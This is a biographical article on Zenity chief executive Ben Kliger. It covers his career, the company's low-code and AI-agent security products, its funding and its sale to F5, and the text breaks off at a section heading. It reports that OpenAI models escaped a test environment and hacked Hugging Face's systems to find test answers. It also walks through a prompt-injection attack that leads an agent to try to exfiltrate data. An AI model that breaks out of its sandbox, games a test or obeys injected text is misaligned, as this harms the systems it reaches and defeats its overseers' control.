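# Ben Kliger: career before Zenity and leadership of the company

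## Education and jobs before Zenity, 2006 to 2021

Ben Kliger is an Israeli cybersecurity executive who founded Zenity with Michael Bargury in 2021 and has been its chief executive since. Zenity sells security software to large companies. It first covered low-code and no-code tools, which let people build applications and automations with little or no programming. It later added copilots, AI assistants built into workplace software that can read company data and help with tasks. Its main business now is securing AI agents, which use an AI model to plan and take actions in other systems with limited human direction. Zenity has raised money by selling new shares to investors in funding rounds, usually called seed and then Series A, B and C. Dina (2026), in *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*, reported the latest round in August 2026. Gilad (2026), in *אקזיט סייבר*, put Zenity's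 valuation that August, the price of the whole company implied by what investors paid for their shares, at $500 million. On 3 December 2026 the US company F5 agreed to buy Zenity.

Kliger had worked for the Israeli state, a consulting firm, a startup and Microsoft by the time he started Zenity at about 33. The fullest account of those years is *Following in the footsteps of Wiz*, a May 2026 Globes profile in which he describes his career in the first person. *Ben Kliger*, a page on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, adds years and job titles.

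### Unit 8200 and the Prime Minister's Office

Kliger studied computer science, physics and chemistry in high school. After finishing in 2006, he enlisted in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence and cyber unit. He started as a systems operator, moved to cybersecurity after about two years, and later signed on for an extra year, though not as an officer. Nadav Zafrir, now chief executive of the security company Check Point, presented Kliger's team with the unit commander's prize. Kliger told Globes he felt he was playing a part in national security and in saving lives, but he did not say what the team had done to win the prize.

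Most of what Kliger says he took from the unit concerns responsibility. In interview remarks in *From Unit 8200 to Enterprise Security*, he calls the service life-changing because people lead important projects there at a very early stage. According to the article, he learned there to trust young people with critical systems and to keep challenging accepted thinking, and he later brought both habits to Zenity. A podcast summary on Podbean adds that he gained a lasting network of friends and colleagues. Kliger made these remarks as a founder promoting his company, so they are better evidence of how he presents his service than of what he did in it.

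Right after his discharge, he worked for about a year at the Prime Minister's Office. The Org lists his title there as product manager, a job that normally involves deciding what a product should do and guiding the engineers who build it. He later held the same kind of job at Fortscale and Microsoft. He told Globes nothing about his work at the Prime Minister's Office or what he learned from it.

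### Deloitte and Fortscale

Kliger spent two years as a cybersecurity consultant at Deloitte, the consulting and accounting firm. For Israeli and global organisations, he installed data security systems and did penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. This was his first experience of civilian cybersecurity, and he says it taught him how large companies manage it. He describes those years as a leap forward.

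In 2014 he joined the startup Fortscale as a product manager and one of its first 20 employees. Fortscale looked for threats in users' behaviour, because an attacker who logs in with an employee's stolen password will probably not behave like that employee. The company told StartupBeat that its software collected the activity logs a business already kept in separate systems and ran machine learning over them. It used a user's past activity and their peers' activity to produce a profile and a risk score, which showed security staff whom to investigate first.

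Kliger remembers long hours and a chaotic, competitive market at Fortscale. He says he learned there what a startup can offer in cybersecurity, whereas at Deloitte he had seen security from the side of the companies that buy it. The security company RSA later bought Fortscale. The Org mentions the purchase and 2014 in the same phrase, but the year refers to Kliger's job at Fortscale.

### Microsoft

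Kliger has said that he already wanted to start a business when he took a job at a large US corporation, and that he took it because he felt he lacked the full picture. According to Podbean's summary, he had always hoped to found a technology company. Both accounts date from after he had founded one, so hindsight may make his plan seem clearer than it was.

Microsoft hired him as a product manager in cloud security. The Org lists his titles there as senior product manager, then senior product management manager, then principal product management manager. The last two fit his statement to Globes that Microsoft promoted him to lead a group of product managers. His managers included Assaf Rappaport and Yinon Costica, who later founded the security company Wiz. He says he learned from them how to shape an organisation and how to set and reach a goal. He also met Bargury in the cloud security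 division.

Kliger told Globes that he led "one of the company's first products in the field" but did not name it. His patents are the best clue to what it was. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists 15 US patents with Kliger as an inventor. The newest, from March 2025, lists only him and Bargury and most likely comes from Zenity. The patent office issued the other 14 between April 2020 and August 2022. Moshe Israel, a Microsoft co-inventor, appears on 12 of those, and Bargury on at least five. The subjects of these patents include firewall settings, unused network ports, decoy machines that lure attackers, and rules about who may use which resource.

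One of them resembles a product that Microsoft shipped. Israel, Yaari and colleagues (2020), in *Generation of application allowed lists for machines*, worked on a problem with a well-known defence. A computer that runs only approved programs will refuse most malware, including malware that nobody has seen before. But somebody has to write the list of approved programs and keep it current, and a large organisation may have thousands of servers and thousands of office computers. The seven inventors, Kliger among them, proposed to derive the lists from what the machines already do:

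1. The system collects a log of the programs that each machine runs. It sets part of the log aside for testing, for instance the last week of four.
2. It groups machines that run similar programs and writes one list for each group. In a worked example with five machines and seven programs, three machines share a list of four programs and the other two share a list of five.
3. It checks each list against the part of the log it set aside. If a machine ran something in that last week that the list would have blocked, the list may be wrong for that machine.
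4. It can then run the list for a trial period in which it records violations and blocks nothing. An administrator can review the list before the blocking starts.

Some machines, such as spare computers that different departments borrow, are too erratic for this. The system can leave them out, and an administrator can write their lists by hand.

Microsoft filed that application on 21 December 2016. Less than ten months later, it published *How Azure Security Center uses machine learning to enable adaptive application control* (2017), about a new feature in its security service for cloud customers. The feature analysed the behaviour of a customer's virtual machines (computers simulated in software) and identified the programs they normally ran. It then grouped the machines, assessed whether each group suited a list of approved programs, and recommended the rules. New rules always began by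 raising alerts without blocking programs, and the customer could turn on blocking later. At that point, the feature was in limited public preview for Windows machines.

The design and timing match the patent closely, but Microsoft's post names none of the feature's designers, and a patent lists contributors to an idea without showing who led the product. Kliger is unlikely to have led Azure Security Center from the start, although the whole service would fit the word "first" better than one feature inside it. SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security* dates the service's preview to December 2015, when he had probably been at Microsoft for only a few months. Adaptive application control is therefore the most likely candidate for the product he meant, but this is still a guess.

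*Access control manager* (Kliger, Hudis and colleagues, 2020), a second patent, is more clearly his because he is the first-named inventor. It covers cloud permissions. Employees need enough access to do their jobs, but too much access lets an intruder who takes over one account do more damage. Administrators can set permissions for each person and resource, but the lists grow, people change roles, and in practice nobody maintains the lists properly.

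The proposed system starts with a table of what each user did to each resource over a period of time. It turns those actions into an expected permission, which is tighter than the loosest one available. For example, someone who has only read a database might get permission to read it but not to change it. The system then groups users and resources at the same time, a technique known as biclustering, so that people who use the same things in the same way end up together. It produces draft groups with recommended permissions, which an administrator can edit.

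Microsoft filed this application on 29 June 2017. Both inventions use records of past behaviour to limit what software or people may do, and both let an administrator overrule the result. Fortscale had also used activity logs, but to spot suspicious users after they had acted.

### Degrees and dates

Globes and The Org both report that Kliger has a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering and management from Tel Aviv University. He also took an MBA while at Microsoft, specialising in finance, accounting and technological entrepreneurship. The Org says he completed it at Tel Aviv University in 2018, while Globes does not name the university. Both describe the specialisation in the same words, which suggests that the descriptions came from Kliger.

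Most of the dates agree once allowance is made for rounding.

| Stage | Kliger's account in Globes | Year in The Org | Dates that fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 | No years given | Began 2006 | 2006 to 2010 or 2011 |
| Prime Minister's Office | About a year | Began 2011 | 2011 to 2012 |
| Deloitte | Two years | Began 2012 | 2012 to 2014 |
| Bachelor's degree | Completed around his time at the Prime Minister's Office | Finished 2014 | Finished 2014 |
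| Fortscale | Two years from 2014 | Began 2014 | Early 2014 to late 2015 |
| Microsoft | Five and a half years, left 2021 | Began 2015 | Late 2015 to mid-2021 |
| MBA | During his time at Microsoft | Finished 2018 | Finished 2018 |

The Org provides only a limited check on Globes, because such profiles usually draw on what people publish about themselves. The guest biography in *How Zenity Built Enterprise Trust Through Knowledge-First GTM* doesn't help either, because its career text is nearly identical to The Org's. The patents are the only outside record of any of these jobs. They link Kliger to Microsoft by December 2016, which is too late to show whether he joined in 2015 or 2016.

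The dates for the start of his career fit together well. Israeli men owed three years of military service at the time, so a recruit who enlisted in 2006 and served an extra year would have left in 2010 or a little later, just before The Org places him at the Prime Minister's Office. Zenity's *Ben Kliger*, his author page on the company's website, credits him with more than 18 years in cybersecurity, and he gave the same figure in Pulse 2.0's *Zenity*, a 2024 interview. Counting back 18 years from 2024 gives 2006, so the figure includes his first two years in the military, before he moved to cybersecurity.

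The date of Kliger's bachelor's degree is less clear. He says he completed it while working at the Prime Minister's Office, a job that ended around 2012, but The Org lists 2014. He may mean only that he was studying while he worked there, in which case he finished during his time at Deloitte or soon after he joined Fortscale.

The main conflict is over when Kliger moved from Fortscale to Microsoft. Two full years at Fortscale from any point in 2014 would end in 2016, but The Org has him at Microsoft in 2015. He also gives different lengths for his time at Microsoft, five and a half years in Globes and nearly six in Pulse 2.0. A start at Microsoft in the second half of 2015 fits these accounts best. He would then have spent a little under two years at Fortscale, which most people would round up, and if he left Microsoft in the spring or summer of 2021, either figure could describe his time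 there. A 2016 start fits less well, because nearly six years from then would run to the end of 2021, leaving almost no time to found Zenity that year.

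## Founding Zenity to secure low-code applications, 2021 to 2023

Kliger told Pulse 2.0 that he and Bargury got along immediately when they met at Microsoft and became good friends. In their daily work, he said, they saw employees across the company building applications, automations, reports and bots without the IT department. Many of these had poor security settings and access to sensitive internal data.

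Bargury had also served in Unit 8200. The Org's *Michael Bargury* dates his military service from 2010 and his work at Microsoft from 2015. At Microsoft, he became a senior architect in the office of the cloud security division's chief technology officer, and he earned a degree in mathematics and computer science at Tel Aviv University while working there. At Zenity, Kliger became chief executive and Bargury chief technology officer.

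In the early 2024 podcast interview *Securing Citizen Development*, Kliger told Brett that his product group at Microsoft was responsible for Microsoft Defender for Cloud, formerly Azure Security Center, and that he had led it. He called Defender for Cloud one of the first cloud security products for large companies, so the unnamed "first" product he mentioned to Globes was more likely the whole service than adaptive application control.

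The founders have given slightly different accounts of how they got their idea. In an interview with CyberTalk (2022), they described the frustrations of large companies they dealt with as Microsoft employees, but in the later Pulse 2.0 interview, the company with the problem was Microsoft itself. Both accounts may be true. Kliger also told Globes that he and Bargury started thinking about a company after he left Microsoft. He had wanted to found one for years, probably since before he had the idea for Zenity.

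By the account of Zenity's founders, security teams could either let employees build what they liked and accept the leaks, or forbid it and hold the business back. Kliger said in M12's *Founders Feature* (2025), an interview with Microsoft's venture fund, that most security teams chose to forbid it. He wanted to sell them a way to allow it.

### How an office worker's application can leak records

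A human resources employee who wants to replace a sick-leave spreadsheet with a small application might build it in Power Apps, Microsoft's low-code tool.

1. The application has to read the sick-leave database. She connects it with her own login, because getting separate access from IT would take time and might end in a refusal. Many low-code platforms allow this, according to Dark Reading, and everyone who uses the application then shares its builder's credentials.
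2. She has to decide who may open the application. In this example, the sharing setting starts at "everyone in the organisation", and she leaves it there.
3. "Everyone" includes guests. Companies give guest accounts to outsiders, such as contractors, so that they can join a chat channel or open shared files. As The Register's *Microsoft 365 guest accounts + Power Apps = security nightmare* (2023) explains, sharing an application with a whole organisation shares it with the guests too.
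4. A contractor, or someone who has stolen the contractor's password, signs in and opens the application. The request reaches the database under the human resources employee's login, so the database returns the records.

Guests do not normally have a licence for Power Apps, but Bargury showed at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023 that a free trial licence was enough for the attack. He blamed users' mistakes for making it possible, though he thought Microsoft was partly responsible.

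Companies that write their own software usually run automated checks on it before release. Some tools search the source code for dangerous patterns, such as a database query that includes whatever a visitor typed. Others attack the running program or look for known flaws in third-party components. These tools would probably find nothing wrong with the sick-leave application, because each part works as designed and the danger comes from combining sensitive data, a borrowed login and too wide an audience.

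In *Why So Many Security Experts Are Concerned About Low-Code/No-Code Apps*, Bargury (2022) argued that ordinary scanners provide little value for low-code applications because they cannot interpret business logic, meaning what an application is supposed to do and for whom. In many cases the customer cannot see the code at all. Low-code applications can also contain the kinds of flaw that scanners look for, he wrote, so they still need testing.

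Often the security team does not know the application exists. Bargury described platforms on which administrators can look inside an application only after making themselves its owner, one application at a time. Other platforms let employees build in private folders, where administrators can see only the number of applications. At one large organisation, the finance team built an expenses application that employees quickly adopted, and IT and security took some time to notice it.

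The best outside evidence for the problem came in August 2021, a few months after Zenity started. The security company UpGuard reported in *By Design* (2021) that websites built with Power Apps had exposed 38 million records, including Covid-19 vaccination appointments and job applicants' Social Security numbers. When a builder turned on a data feed for a list of records, anyone on the internet could read the list unless the builder also turned on a separate permissions setting, which was off by default. Microsoft first told UpGuard that this behaviour was by design, but later changed the default.

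Several government bodies had reviewed the security of their applications without finding the fault, which supports Bargury's point about existing checks. UpGuard notified 47 organisations, including Microsoft. One of Microsoft's exposed lists held 332,000 email addresses and employee IDs used for payroll, so Kliger's description of poorly secured applications inside the company is at least plausible.

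But the leak is weaker evidence about mistakes by office workers. Forrester concluded in *Our Take On The Microsoft Power Apps Portals Data Leak* that IT teams had introduced most of these flaws, and perhaps all of them. It inferred this from the type of project, without counting who had built each one. Its analysts reasoned that many companies do not let business staff build public websites, and that someone without technical training would be unlikely to turn on that kind of feed. They also thought that tools for untrained builders needed safe defaults even more urgently than tools for programmers.

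### What the first product did

Zenity's first product checked how people had set up their applications, so it did not need the source code. It connected to the low-code platforms a company used and made an inventory of what employees had built there. According to SiliconANGLE's *Zenity raises $5M in seed funding* (2021), the software then assessed each application's logic, security settings, permissions and data flows. It scanned continuously, since an employee can change an application at any time. When it found a violation of the company's rules, it raised an alert and suggested a fix. Administrators could also have it enforce some rules automatically.

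In the sick-leave example, such a check could show that a widely shared application was reading health data through one person's login. The security team could then limit access to human resources and keep the application running.

The claim that Zenity was first comes from people with a stake in the company. Its founders told CyberTalk that no technology for securing low-code applications had existed before Zenity. In November 2021, the company made a narrower claim to VentureBeat, that it had the only such product covering several platforms. The investment firm Intel Capital made a similar case in *Secure Low-Code/ No Code App Development*, which explained why the firm had just invested in Zenity.

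Kliger gave his most detailed figures on results in 2024, when the product also covered copilots and agents. He told Pulse 2.0 that a technology company among the 100 largest US firms used Zenity to manage more than a million applications, bots and other tools. Within three months, he said, it had found 90,000 vulnerabilities and dealt with 80,000 of them. The causes included default settings that employees had not changed and guests with access to sensitive data. He did not name the customer, which makes the figures hard to check.

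### First dates and the seed round

The sources give two dates for Zenity's start. Zonebourse, a financial-data website, lists Kliger as founder and chief executive from 24 February 2021. This may be when the company was legally registered, but the site does not explain the date. The timeline on Zenity's website begins with the launch of its platform in April 2021. The product is unlikely to have been finished by then, because the same timeline puts general availability, when a product goes on open sale, in January 2022. VentureBeat describes the April launch as that of the company, which is more plausible.

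Zenity stayed out of public view until 23 November 2021, when it announced a $5 million seed round led by the venture capital firms Vertex Ventures and UpWest, as CTech's *Zenity comes out of stealth with $5 million Seed round* (2021) reported. Gerhard Eschelbeck, a former head of security at Google, and Tom Fisher, a former chief information officer of the software company SuccessFactors, also invested, and both now advise Zenity.

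The investors had probably committed the money well before the announcement. Kliger told Globes that funding came within a few months, in what he called a crazy year for technology companies. By November, Zenity already had 15 employees and said that Fortune 500 companies were using its product. It planned to spend the seed money on research and development, marketing and sales, and to double its staff in 2022.

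None of the three news reports from that week gave a valuation. Five years later, Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) put it at $15 million, without specifying whether this included the new $5 million. The investors bought a third of the company if it did, or a quarter if it did not, since the company would then have been worth $20 million after the investment.

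### Kliger's early case for low-code security

Kliger spent much of 2022 explaining the problem to potential customers, and he usually praised low-code tools first. In *Take V* (2022), an interview published by Vertex Holdings, the parent company of his seed investor, he called them "beautiful technologies" that spare employees the wait for IT. He also said that many people did not understand how deeply the tools had already spread through their organisations.

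That October, Kliger (2022) described the risks at greater length in *Why Low-Code/No-Code App Development Has Inherent Security Risks*, beginning with the division of responsibility. The platform's maker has to keep hackers out of the platform, but the customer is responsible for what its own employees build there. For example, if an employee's application shows an administrator's password to every user, the customer has to find and fix the flaw.

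The UpGuard case complicates this division. The organisations had misconfigured their websites, as Kliger's argument would suggest, but Microsoft had chosen the default that made the mistake easy, and only Microsoft could change that default for everyone.

Kliger also argued that low-code applications add to shadow IT, the software that staff use without the IT department's approval, and that a forgotten application can keep leaking data. He said most people who build these applications have no security training, and he doubted that warnings inside the tools would help, because many users would not understand them. He thought it would be hard to teach every builder secure development, so companies needed software to check their work, the kind of product Zenity sold. He also advised readers to choose platforms that work with outside security tools.

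Some of his supporting numbers were weak. He cited estimates that shadow IT accounts for at least half of IT spending and about 30% of security breaches, but those figures cover all unapproved technology. In the 2024 podcast, he said the research firm Gartner expected employees who aren't professional developers to do 75% of companies' development by 2025. Intel Capital describes the forecast differently, with low-code tools accounting for 75% of new application development by 2026. Professional programmers also use these tools, so this version is a much weaker claim about office workers.

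He also pointed readers to a list of the ten main low-code risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Account impersonation, the fault in the first step of the sick-leave example, is at the top. Bargury is the first contributor named on the list, and Zenity sponsors the project, though people from Microsoft and other companies also contributed. In TechBullion's *The Future of Low-Code/ No-Code Tech and Its Security Risks*, Kliger mentioned Bargury's role, but he left it out of his October article.

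In a Zenity post at the end of 2022, Kliger repeated Forrester's prediction that low-code tools would cause a headline data breach at a major company in 2023. He warned that careless organisations faced an unpleasant surprise. *A Year in the Life*, his review of 2023 for Zenity, mentions no such breach.

### Series A and the move to New York

Intel Capital led Zenity's next funding round, a $16.5 million Series A, according to its announcement, *Zenity Raises $16.5 Million Series A to Enhance Low-Code/No-Code Security* (12 September 2023). Vertex Ventures and UpWest invested again, and Gefen Capital and B5 joined them. Yoni Greifman, an investment director at Intel Capital, joined Zenity's board. Zenity planned to use the money to hire more engineers, security researchers and product staff in Tel Aviv and to expand its sales and marketing team in North America.

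Kliger later told Pulse 2.0 that the round took place in October 2023. He was probably misremembering, because he and Bargury had said September in an earlier interview with Pulse 2.0, and Zenity's timeline also lists it under September. The two announced rounds total $21.5 million, slightly less than the "over $22 million" the founders gave in that earlier interview.

The founders had targeted very large companies from the start. In the earlier Pulse 2.0 interview, they said they worked with the data security company Varonis, the communications technology company Telit, the Israeli health provider Clalit and the payments company Payoneer. They said non-disclosure agreements covered several of their largest customers. Kliger told Brett that he was looking for firms of Fortune 1000 size that relied heavily on platforms such as Microsoft's and Salesforce's, and that Zenity usually approached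 their heads of security.

Many such companies are in the United States, where Zenity hired its first six employees in 2023, all in sales and marketing. Kliger moved to New York the same year. He told Globes that he wanted to be closer to the company's biggest customers, who were on the East Coast, and that he and his family would definitely return to Israel.

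## Turning to AI agents and raising larger rounds, late 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, two months after Zenity announced its Series A, Microsoft introduced Copilot Studio, a low-code tool that let employees build their own copilots. On 22 November, Zenity announced that its product could secure these copilots and called itself the first company able to do so.

In a Zenity post about the launch, Kliger gave the example of someone in accounting who builds a bot that tells colleagues how much money is left for office equipment. The bot has to read a database, and Kliger wrote that builders usually connect it with their own login, partly because some connections do so by default. The sick-leave application had the same fault, and checking the settings could reveal it in both. For Copilot Studio, Zenity offered much the same service as before: an inventory of what employees had built, a list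 of each copilot's components, warnings about leaks, and automated fixes.

On 2 May 2024, Zenity announced support for Copilot for Microsoft 365, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, which employees mostly used without building anything. Employees could connect it to other systems with plugins, and Kliger said Zenity would find problems such as access by outsiders and login details stored in the plugins. Later that year, Zenity added tools to detect and prevent attacks on the assistant, which meant its software could also monitor copilots in use.

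In his review of 2024, Kliger called AI agents the year's "bold step forward". In 2025, Zenity introduced a way to block unsafe agent actions as they occurred in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, and on employees' devices. By August 2026, its product also covered ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini, coding agents such as Claude and Codex, and agents that companies had built themselves on Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services.

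### Kliger's claims of continuity and foresight

Kliger told M12 in July 2025 that this change was "not a pivot, but a natural progression", because everything Zenity did for low-code applied directly to agents. He had earlier told Pulse 2.0 that copilots, like low-code, brought people with no development skills closer to technology.

That argument works well for agents that office workers build, because a security team still has to find out which agents exist, whose login each one uses and who can open it. But "everything" is an overstatement. A low-code application mostly follows the steps its builder set, so a security team can predict much of what it will do from its settings. An agent chooses its steps as it works, and text it reads along the way can change them. Zenity had to develop new tools to detect and block harmful actions. It also had to cover coding agents, whose users include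 the professional programmers it had left out of its original pitch.

In August 2026, Kliger wrote in a Zenity post about the Series C that he and Bargury had started the company believing AI would let millions of people build and automate work. He said they had also expected to protect "systems that think, decide, and act on their own". In another post, *The Vendor to Beat, Built Before the Category Had a Name*, he said the company had made a call about AI agents "a few years ago" that most of the industry was not ready to hear.

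Zenity's 2021 product does not support this. The company's timeline describes the April 2021 product as a platform for low-code and no-code development and first mentions copilots in November 2023. In his 2022 articles and interviews, Kliger discussed untrained builders and the applications they left behind. In September 2023, more than nine months after the release of ChatGPT, Zenity's Series A announcement, published by Intel Capital, still called it the first company focused on low-code and no-code security. Kliger wrote two months later that Zenity had closed that round "with one eye" on generative AI, which is plausible for 2023 but offers little evidence about 2021.

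He may have held the belief privately, but he has also given more modest accounts that fit the evidence better. In the Series C announcement, he said the founders had believed that software development was no longer only for highly skilled engineers. In May 2026, he told Globes that Zenity had begun with low-code protection and that "the road to today's product was already short." The founders did see early that untrained employees would build software their security teams could not follow, and that software later came to include agents.

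*The Agent Is the New Perimeter* (2026), by Zenity's newest lead investor, Norwest, praises the product as built for its purpose from end to end and "not retrofitted from a prior paradigm". That is hard to reconcile with Kliger's own description of extending a low-code product.

### M12 and the Series B

M12, Microsoft's venture arm, made a strategic investment in Zenity in July 2024, meaning that the investor also had a business interest in the startup. Kliger told Pulse 2.0 that Microsoft was the world's largest provider of low-code and agent-building software, and that the two companies would sell jointly to their shared customers. He did not say how much M12 had invested.

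A year later, he told M12 that the relationship had helped Zenity's sales and given it access to Microsoft's internal security teams, which it worked with on customers' problems. M12 published the interview on its own blog, so he was unlikely to dwell on any drawbacks. Zenity depended on Microsoft's platforms for much of its business while pointing out their weaknesses. Zenity Labs, its security research team, has demonstrated attacks on AI products from several large companies, including one on Microsoft 365 Copilot a month after M12 invested.

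On 29 October 2024, Zenity announced a $38 million Series B led jointly by investor Dan Loeb's Third Point Ventures and the investment firm DTCP. Intel Capital and Vertex Ventures also invested. Zenity planned to hire more people in product, engineering, sales and marketing, and to start a programme for partner companies.

The Series B announcement described Zenity as securing agentic AI, but its main statistic was still about low-code platforms. Zenity's researchers had found that the average large company had nearly 80,000 agents, applications and automations built on these platforms, and that over 62% of them had a vulnerability. The announcement did not say how many of the 80,000 were agents.

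### The Series C and the total raised

Norwest led the $125 million Series C, which Zenity announced on 3 August 2026. Qumra Capital, SoftBank Vision Fund 2, Hitachi Ventures and LG Technology Ventures joined as new investors, alongside Vertex, Third Point, DTCP and Intel Capital. Globes reported that the person who had led Intel Capital's investment in Zenity had since moved to Qumra. Zenity planned to spend the money on its product, on Zenity Labs and on expansion, particularly in Europe and Asia-Pacific.

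Calcalist's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C* reported that around $10 million of the round paid for shares that some employees and founders sold. Zenity therefore received about $115 million. Calcalist did not say whether Kliger was among the sellers.

The announcement quotes the head of security at SoftBank Corp., the SoftBank group's telecoms business, who said that Zenity let his company deploy agents with confidence. His company belongs to the same group as SoftBank Vision Fund 2, which had just invested in Zenity.

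Kliger would not disclose the valuation to Fortune. *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* (Gordon, 2026) reports that he also declined to discuss profitability or whether Zenity was considering a stock market listing. Globes published the $500 million figure in December without naming a source. The investors bought a quarter of the company if that figure included the new money, or about a fifth if it did not. Either way, the valuation was more than 30 times the seed valuation that Globes gave.

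| Date | Investment | Lead investor | Amount | Total without M12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Seed | Vertex Ventures and UpWest | $5 million | $5 million |
| September 2023 | Series A | Intel Capital | $16.5 million | $21.5 million |
| July 2024 | Strategic investment | M12 | Not disclosed | $21.5 million |
| October 2024 | Series B | Third Point Ventures and DTCP | $38 million | $59.5 million |
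| August 2026 | Series C | Norwest | $125 million | $184.5 million |

Calcalist put Zenity's total funding at about $185 million, and Globes attributed the same figure to PitchBook, a financial database. The four rounds with known amounts add up to $184.5 million, which leaves almost nothing for M12's investment. That investment may have been very small, the total may omit it, or Zenity may have counted it as part of the Series B.

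The companies' statements don't make clear whether M12 invested in the Series B. Zenity announced that the round followed M12's recent investment, which suggests two separate deals. M12 later wrote that the Series B had "strong support from M12", which suggests that it invested in the round. In May 2026, Kliger told Globes that Zenity had raised about $60 million. He named five investors, but not M12.

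### Kliger's case for controlling what agents do

Kliger argues that protecting the model or screening prompts, as many AI security products do, is not enough for agents, because the harm comes through what an agent does with its access. He told Calcalist in August 2026 that securing agents "and the actions they perform" was becoming critical to the successful adoption of AI.

He explained this most fully in a Zenity post about linking its product to Amazon's cloud security service, a connection that Zenity announced on 19 May 2026. Suppose an agent can reach a company's customer records, shared documents and main database, and someone feeds it a manipulated prompt. A chatbot would give a bad answer, which a person might notice and ignore. The agent acts on the prompt, and the data may be gone before a security tool raises an alert. In his post, Kliger described how an attack might unfold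 and where Zenity would stop it:

1. A phishing email reaches an employee who uses an agent with access to important systems.
2. The attacker targets the agent with a prompt injection, text that it mistakes for an instruction.
3. The agent tries to send data out through a connected tool that has more permissions than it needs.
4. Zenity blocks that action before any data moves, and the agent carries on with its normal work.

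A good prompt filter might have stopped this attack at the second step. In an interview with Safety Detectives, which Zenity republished, Kliger called prompt filtering necessary but "nowhere near enough", and told security teams to ask why an agent did something instead of what the user had typed.

He also gave Safety Detectives an example that suits his argument better. In it, a vague prompt led a company's AI purchasing agent to leak confidential supplier data through a chain of requests to other software. He said no attack was involved, so a filter that looks for malicious text would probably have found nothing. He did not name the company, so the story cannot be checked.

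That summer, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Kliger told Gordon that this was "an industry-defining moment" and that companies had to look beyond what people type into agents and pay more attention to what agents can do.

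The incident supports his premise, since the models did serious harm while pursuing an assigned task. It is weaker evidence for his product, because the models were in an AI developer's own test environment and escaped by exploiting a flaw, whereas Zenity mainly protects agents that companies use in their business. Kliger did not tell Gordon that Zenity would have stopped them.

Kliger overstated part of his argument when he wrote that agents violate every assumption behind older security, including the idea that a company should control who has access to what. In the same post, he warned that the risk begins when someone gives an agent excessive permissions. Limiting permissions is a long-established defence, and his 2017 patent application at Microsoft was about doing it better.

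Judging intent is the hardest part of what Zenity promises. According to its August announcement, the product works out what an agent is for and then allows, changes or blocks each action before it happens. A fixed rule, such as a ban on emailing files outside the company, is easy to apply. Deciding whether an unusual action still serves the agent's purpose is harder, and a wrong decision either blocks useful work or allows harm. The announcement gave no error rates. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, said in SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026) that it would be interesting to see how well Zenity could stop agents from going rogue, and that customers would probably know within a few quarters. F5 has also pointed out that Zenity can enforce its rules only as far as its connections to other companies' platforms allow,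 as Otto (2026) reported in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*.

Kliger has also claimed that companies use agents more widely than the evidence supports. In the Series C announcement, he said that experimentation with AI was "long over" and that every organisation on the planet was promoting agents. Norwest's article from the same day puts the share of large organisations that have deployed them at only 17%, though more than 60% expect to do so within two years.

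However, incidents may already be common. The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit* cites an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 47% of organisations reported a security incident related to AI agents in the previous year. That is far more than the 17% in Norwest's article, so the two figures are probably based on different samples or definitions of an agent.

### Staff, revenue and customers

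Zenity grew quickly after it turned to agents, though most of the figures come from Kliger or the company. Kliger told Pulse 2.0 that Zenity had 60 employees. The interview must date from late 2024, because he called the Series B recent and said M12 had invested "in July of this year". In his review of 2024, he wrote that the company had hired 35 people in the past year, which would be more than half of its staff.

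In May 2026, Kliger told Globes that Zenity had about 230 employees, roughly 150 in Israel and 80 in the United States. By that count, the workforce had nearly quadrupled in about a year and a half, before the Series C. In December, Globes reported 260 employees, and The Jerusalem Post reported that 160 of them were in Israel.

Kliger told Globes and Calcalist that annual revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars. He also told Calcalist that it had tripled in each of the past two years and was on track to triple again in 2026. DTCP's head of Israel had described similar growth when the Series B closed, but his firm had just invested.

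The Jerusalem Post reported that F5 expects about $20 million of revenue from Zenity in F5's 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September. F5 plans to complete the purchase between January and March, so that sum would cover six to nine months, a rate of roughly $27 million to $40 million a year. This is consistent with the lower end of "tens of millions". But if Zenity already earned at least $20 million a year in 2026, another tripling would bring its revenue to $60 million or more, so F5 seems either to expect slower growth or to have made a cautious forecast.

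Zenity says most of its customers are very large companies, including some in the Fortune 500, but it does not say how many customers it has. Kliger wrote that their number grew by 300% in 2024. Literally, that means four times as many as the year before, but companies often use such figures loosely.

The best-known result is still the one Kliger gave Pulse 2.0, of a technology company that dealt with 80,000 of 90,000 vulnerabilities. Norwest has since published results for three more unnamed customers:

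- A technology company among the 20 largest US firms fixed 90% of its vulnerabilities with two full-time employees.
- A financial company among the 50 largest cut its risk by 80% across more than 150,000 applications, agents and other items, while its number of agents grew by 180%.
- A consulting firm among the 200 largest reduced violations by 90%, and the software fixed 95% of the high-risk cases automatically.

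The technology company in Norwest's list may be the same one that Kliger described, since 80,000 out of 90,000 is 89%. Norwest did not explain how the financial company's risk was measured. All these results seem to be based on problems that Zenity's own software found. They suggest that customers use the product and act on its warnings, but they don't show how many attacks or leaks it prevented.

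On 17 April 2026, the research firm Gartner called Zenity the "company to beat" in AI agent governance. According to the extract in Zenity's Series C announcement, Gartner based this on the product's design around agents, its ability to consider intent when detecting threats, and continued interest from users. The announcement also includes Gartner's disclaimer that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact, and do not endorse any company or product.

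## The agreed sale to F5 and Kliger's position in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, four months after Zenity announced its Series C, F5 signed an agreement to buy all of Zenity's shares. F5 is based in Seattle and was founded in 1996. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its business as network management software and cybersecurity tools. Many of its products process the data passing between a customer's applications and the people or programs that use them.

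### From rumour to agreement

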